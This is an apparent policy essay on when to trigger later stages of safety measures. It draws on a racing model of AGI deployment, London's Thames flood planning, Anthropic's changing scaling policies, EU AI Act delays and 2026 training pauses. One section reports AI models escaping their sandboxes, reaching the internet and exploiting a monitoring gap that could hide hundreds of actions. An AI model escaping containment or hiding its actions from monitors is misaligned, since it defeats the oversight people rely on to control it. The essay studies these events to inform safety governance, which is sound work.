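Gan and Bostrom both let one decision-maker choose the date. A developer with rivals may not have this choice. In a May 2026 draft, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan models two players racing to deploy AGI when only the first to deploy gains anything and a catastrophe would harm both.

In a simplified example, the first player to deploy has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. A player who is sure that the rival is about to deploy expects to lose 200 by waiting but only 120 by deploying first, because an 80 percent chance at the prize is worth 80. The player therefore deploys, even though both would be better off if neither did. Deploying first would still be better by 80 if each player stood to lose 10,000, because the harm is the same whoever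 causes it. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

The result changes if a player expects the rival to wait. In the example, deploying then carries an expected loss of 120, while waiting carries none, so both players prefer to wait. Tan discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players before the race begins, whereas a player already in a race has to assume that the other will continue. Both results can hold, and which one applies depends on what each side believes about the other. OpenAI's suspension of training in September 2026 suggests that a leading developer will sometimes stop without an agreement,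 though training and deployment are different decisions.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm. In the example, this works if the extra penalty for causing a catastrophe is more than 400. Tan argues that the threat would deter developers even though no court could collect the penalty after human extinction, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. The second is to share the prize. If the winner had to give half to the loser, neither would gain by going first. Tan also expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race, because they leave the prize unchanged.

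The pressure is weaker than in the model if the second developer can still earn a good return, as companies with similar products do today. The model also assumes that one player's delay doesn't make the eventual deployment safer. Gan's 12-month limit reflects a milder view of competition, in which a leader can wait for a known period without losing too much.

Under Tan's assumptions, a developer gains nothing by waiting for better safety technology that its rival will not use. It can still gain from technology that causes no delay and is also adopted by the rival. If published safety research cut the chance of catastrophe in the example from 20 to 10 percent for both players, the advantage of deploying first would rise slightly, from 80 to 90, so the race wouldn't slow down. But each player's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from 200 to 100, which is more than the expected value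 of winning.

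## Deciding when to build the next stage

A developer who builds a safety measure in stages needs a rule for deciding when to build the next stage. The rule must specify what to monitor, how high it can rise before work starts, and who must then act. London's flood planners have used such a rule since 2012.

### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, keeps tidal surges out of London. Its designers gave it a useful life of 60 years, based on their climate assumptions in the early 1970s. A case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. Planners therefore have to commit to the next defence decades before they know how high the water will be.

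The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which ran from 2003 to 2009, used "adaptation pathways" to decide when to build flood defences. A pathway is a sequence of measures, each due when conditions reach a level that the existing defences can't handle. The project drew up four, according to *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, and planners can adjust each one to how fast the sea actually rises. They also set "decision points" in advance, by taking the date they expect to need the next defence and subtracting the time it takes to build.

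The planners watch several indicators because conditions besides the sea also change. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows extreme tides, river flow, habitat area and the number of times a year the barrier closes. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* adds the number of people and homes at risk and the condition of the walls. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

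The agency completed the first full update in 2023. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the date for replacing the barrier stayed at 2070 because sea levels were rising about as fast as the original plan expected. But the agency moved the decision on what to build from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. In effect, it raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also more than doubled the planning time for higher walls downstream of the barrier, from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Upstream, it brought the deadline for higher walls forward from 2065 to 2050, because the barrier has to close more often as the sea rises.

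The review made the choice of design less certain. The original plan favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the costs and benefits of all the options are now much closer together, so the agency is keeping every option open and will reassess them by 2030. It loses little by waiting, because the decision isn't due for another decade.

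The plan also sets deadlines. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives councils until 2030 to produce designs for future riversides, and owners of walls downstream until 2040 to adapt or raise them. Developers who build on the river in the meantime can make their walls easy to raise later.

London's plan is good evidence that regular reviews can bring a deadline forward before an emergency. But London has not yet had to make its most expensive decision, so the plan is weak evidence that a government will pay for the next stage when the deadline comes.

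### How early a trigger has to be

A dangerous AI capability may grow exponentially, which makes a long lead time much harder to allow for. Suppose that the capability doubles every D months and that a measure takes L months to build. For the measure to be ready in time, work must start when the capability has reached this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(-L/D).

If the capability doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times during a 24-month lead time, so the trigger for a measure that takes that long is 1/64 of the dangerous level. For a measure that the developer can activate in 6 months, the trigger is about 1/2.8 of that level. The 4-month figure is illustrative, but it is close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and the 4.2 months implied by METR's data on software tasks, both described earlier.

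| Lead time | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/2.4 | 1/1.7 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/5.9 | 1/2.8 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1/34 | 1/8 |
| 36 months | 1/512 | 1/202 | 1/23 |

In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous once it can finish a hacking job that would take an expert a month, or about 160 hours. At the 4-month pace, the developer has to start the 24-month measure when models can do jobs of two and a half hours, and the 6-month one when they can do jobs of about 57 hours. Existing tests can measure the two-and-a-half-hour level well, but reaching it is little evidence that later models will ever manage a month-long job. Reaching 57 hours would be much stronger evidence, but measuring that level requires longer tests than most that now exist. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert at least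 eight hours.

The time between tests also counts as lead time. A developer who tests every six months may discover a crossing six months late. The developer therefore has to lower the trigger for the 6-month measure from 1/2.8 to 1/8, and the trigger for the 24-month measure from 1/64 to 1/181. Time spent getting a board's approval also adds to the lead time, as planning and approval did on the Thames.

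Mistakes about the growth rate do more harm when the lead time is long. If the capability doubles every 3 months instead of the expected 4, a measure started at 1/64 of the dangerous level will be ready six months after the danger arrives, while one started at 1/2.8 will be about six weeks late. If it doubles every 8 months, the slower measure will be ready two years early. A developer who stages by readiness can limit the harm from overestimating growth by using two triggers, an early one for the slow parts and a later one for activation.

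### Anthropic's thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy that tied its safeguards to triggers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. If the protections weren't ready when a model reached the next level, the company would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

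The first version included a margin for lead time. Anthropic's tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a factor of six away from a threshold, measured in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A later version uses a ninefold increase in effective compute per year to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. That is long enough to activate a safeguard that is nearly ready, but a two-year construction project would need an 81-fold margin.

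Anthropic removed the requirement in October 2024, reasoning that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the margin. The October 2024 update also extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Both reasons are sensible, but the changes left less warning for any measure that takes a long time to build.

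In May 2025, the trigger for the next stage worked much as it should. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. It could act quickly because it had described its plans seven months earlier, when many of the security measures were already working.

That month the company also narrowed what the protections had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required them to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the classifiers was more likely to allow this than a theft was. The argument is plausible, but a company that sets its own requirements can always make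 a trigger easier to satisfy, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because the old requirement was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

The thresholds for AI research were harder to apply. Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument that the company had the risks under control once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy, version 3.0.

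### What replaced the commitments

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections as a firm minimum, but turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. One was security at about RAND's fourth level, which should hold off most state attackers. Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the roadmap's goals, but says they are "not hard commitments".

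Anthropic's main reason was that one developer can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second reason was that the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause or pay for very costly measures. Williams and Freund also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers protection at RAND's fifth level currently impossible.

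Williams and Freund were mostly critical at first. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old commitment would have drawn public scrutiny that a frank risk report will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. They add that if the real problem is that companies have to act together, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation.

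On reflection they viewed the change more favourably. The old commitment let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that nobody would keep. Others have been less forgiving. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists the change among the ways Anthropic's conduct departs from its message. The blogger thezvi discusses Calvin's list at length in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

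The argument about honesty leaves out lead times. The old policy set out protections for two levels beyond current models, although it never clearly defined the higher levels. The new policy covers only the next level, because Anthropic found it "overly rigid" to list controls further ahead. A developer can wait until the next level to add a classifier, but it has to start a shielded building several doublings earlier. The roadmap partly fills this gap with security goals that don't depend on reaching a threshold, but Anthropic can postpone them, as it did with its study of isolated networks.

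### A threshold that Anthropic has now declared met

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The doubling is measured against the fastest progress over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

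On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended stock market filing, based on what it expected from future models. It had warned in its 2 November filing that this might happen soon, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian news report. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in documentation dated the day before the amended filing, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the declaration is about where research is heading and the documentation is about a single model.

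A long lead time requires acting on a forecast. However, most of the work that the policy attaches to this threshold was already under way. That work includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and the internal method of testing classifiers that the company had completed in October. Under the policy, much stronger security at this level remains a recommendation to the industry, so the declaration did not commit the company to building it.

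The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in certain cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then have to wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. Because this requirement depends on competitors' progress as well as on the danger, it may never apply in a close race.

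### When the next stage keeps slipping

Critics of staged plans fear that the later stages will never arrive. The first stage uses up money and political attention, and it makes the rest look less urgent. The cost of the second stage is also certain and immediate, while nobody can point to the catastrophe it would prevent.

Even a small chance of this can cancel the benefit of staging. In the earlier example of a system that costs 100, staging saves 25 on average when the odds of a serious threat are even, before counting any loss while the second stage is being built. Suppose that if the threat is serious, never building the second stage means an expected loss of 1,000, equivalent in that example to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Buying the complete system at the start is then cheaper on average if there is more than about a 5.5 percent chance that the builder fails to add a second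 stage that turns out to be necessary.

The European Union's AI Act shows that a stage can be delayed even when its date is set in law. The Act came into effect in parts, starting with bans on a few practices in February 2025. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

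The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without a delay, companies would have had to spend money on meeting duties before anyone had settled the details, and small firms would have found this hardest. Supporters could also say the delay is limited, since the law still sets firm dates and the parts already in force remain.

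These are good reasons to delay the duties due in August 2026, but they also show that the preparations started too late. The Act set a date for the duties without making sure that the standards would be ready by then. The Commission at first proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the new dates, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. A trigger that depends on preparations needs a final deadline, because otherwise a slow standards body could postpone the law indefinitely. The high-risk duties mostly address unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals, and a 16-month delay to a measure against catastrophe could do far more harm.

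### When the danger arrives before the measure

A developer that lacks a measure it needs can stop and wait. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the environment meant to confine it. OpenAI's largest planned training run went ahead on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. About three weeks later OpenAI paused again, after the September incident in which a model reached the internet.

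The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no way for agents to easily reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

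*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

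On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company had decided to require better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that its models reliably act as people intend. The delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January falls short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

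Anthropic is using the time to build more safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

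All three pauses suited measures that engineers can improve in weeks, but they would have done little for a measure with a two-year lead time. Six weeks is about 6 percent of two years, and if a capability doubles every 4 months, a six-week delay leaves it only about a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been. A short pause can give engineers time to fix an existing network, but a new building or chip still needs an early trigger.

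The pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument that competition keeps a single company from stopping. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet two leading developers accepted delays without a law or binding agreement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of its announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause, but a leading company can evidently withstand a short one.

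### Making the next stage harder to put off

Setting money aside at the start makes the second stage easier to build later. American regulators require the owners of nuclear power plants to save for dismantling them. In the numerical example, the builder could put the 90 for the second stage into a fund for two years and get it back if the threat proves mild. If the fund earns 3 percent a year and the builder could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, this costs about 9. At even odds, the average saving from staging falls from 25 to 16, which is a modest price if there is a real chance that the second stage would otherwise lose its budget.

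A fund works best when money is the main obstacle. Golden Dome's later stage, for instance, depends on what a future Congress will pay for. An AI developer may be shorter of skilled staff and computing power than of money, and it can't store these in a fund. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals on its roadmap. Such a promise would be easier to check than progress towards the goals.

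A government could set an automatic deadline by making a developer's licence to train models above a certain level expire on a fixed date unless the next stage is working. If nobody acted, the licence would lapse, so anyone who wanted a delay would have to argue for it in public. This makes postponement harder but doesn't rule it out, since the EU's lawmakers argued publicly for a delay and won it six days before the deadline. A fixed date also doesn't adjust to how fast the danger is growing. Over two years, a capability grows 8-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 64-fold if it doubles every 4. A better rule would require the next stage by a fixed date or at a fixed level of capability, whichever comes first.

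A developer has reasons to deny that a trigger has been reached, but outside evaluators can judge whether it has. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. On 5 November it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said it believed AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Five days later, Anthropic declared its threshold met, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the declaration. The study does show that outsiders with good access can measure an indicator the public can't see.

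The developer still controls much of what evaluators can publish. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Anthropic's policy is strictest about outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the report leaves out important information. A declaration based on future models does not clearly meet that condition. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun to work with "embedded" evaluators, who have access much like an employee's.

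None of these remedies helps if the danger arrives early. A pause as the default would, because development would stop at the dangerous level until the measure worked. The length of the pause depends on how late the work began. If the pause freezes the capability completely, it has to last

L - D × log₂(dangerous level / level when work began).

With a 24-month lead time and a 4-month doubling time, work that begins at 1/64 of the dangerous level needs no pause. Work that begins at 1/8 needs a pause of 12 months, the longest delay the regulator in Gan's model would allow, and work that begins at half the dangerous level needs 20 months. A developer that has already built the slow parts and can activate the rest in six months would need a pause of only two months in that last case. A default pause therefore gives developers a strong reason to start early, since each month they put off preparing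 may delay development by a month.

Anthropic's old policy had a default of this kind, but the company judged for itself whether it had reached a threshold, could invoke an escape clause, and finally removed the commitment. A law would be harder to change and would apply to domestic rivals too, which answers much of the argument about falling behind. Amodei now proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new leading model. It would also let regulators block any model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would not cover foreign developers, and he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China.

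Such a law would be stronger if developers had to show that a model is safe, because unclear evidence would then lead to a pause. If regulators instead had to show that it is dangerous, development would continue whenever the evidence was unclear, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Calvin has criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress before Amodei's essay, because he thought it set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises a more basic objection, that Amodei has to assume careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, developers might never be able to show that their models are safe, and a pause meant to last until the next stage was ready would have no clear end.
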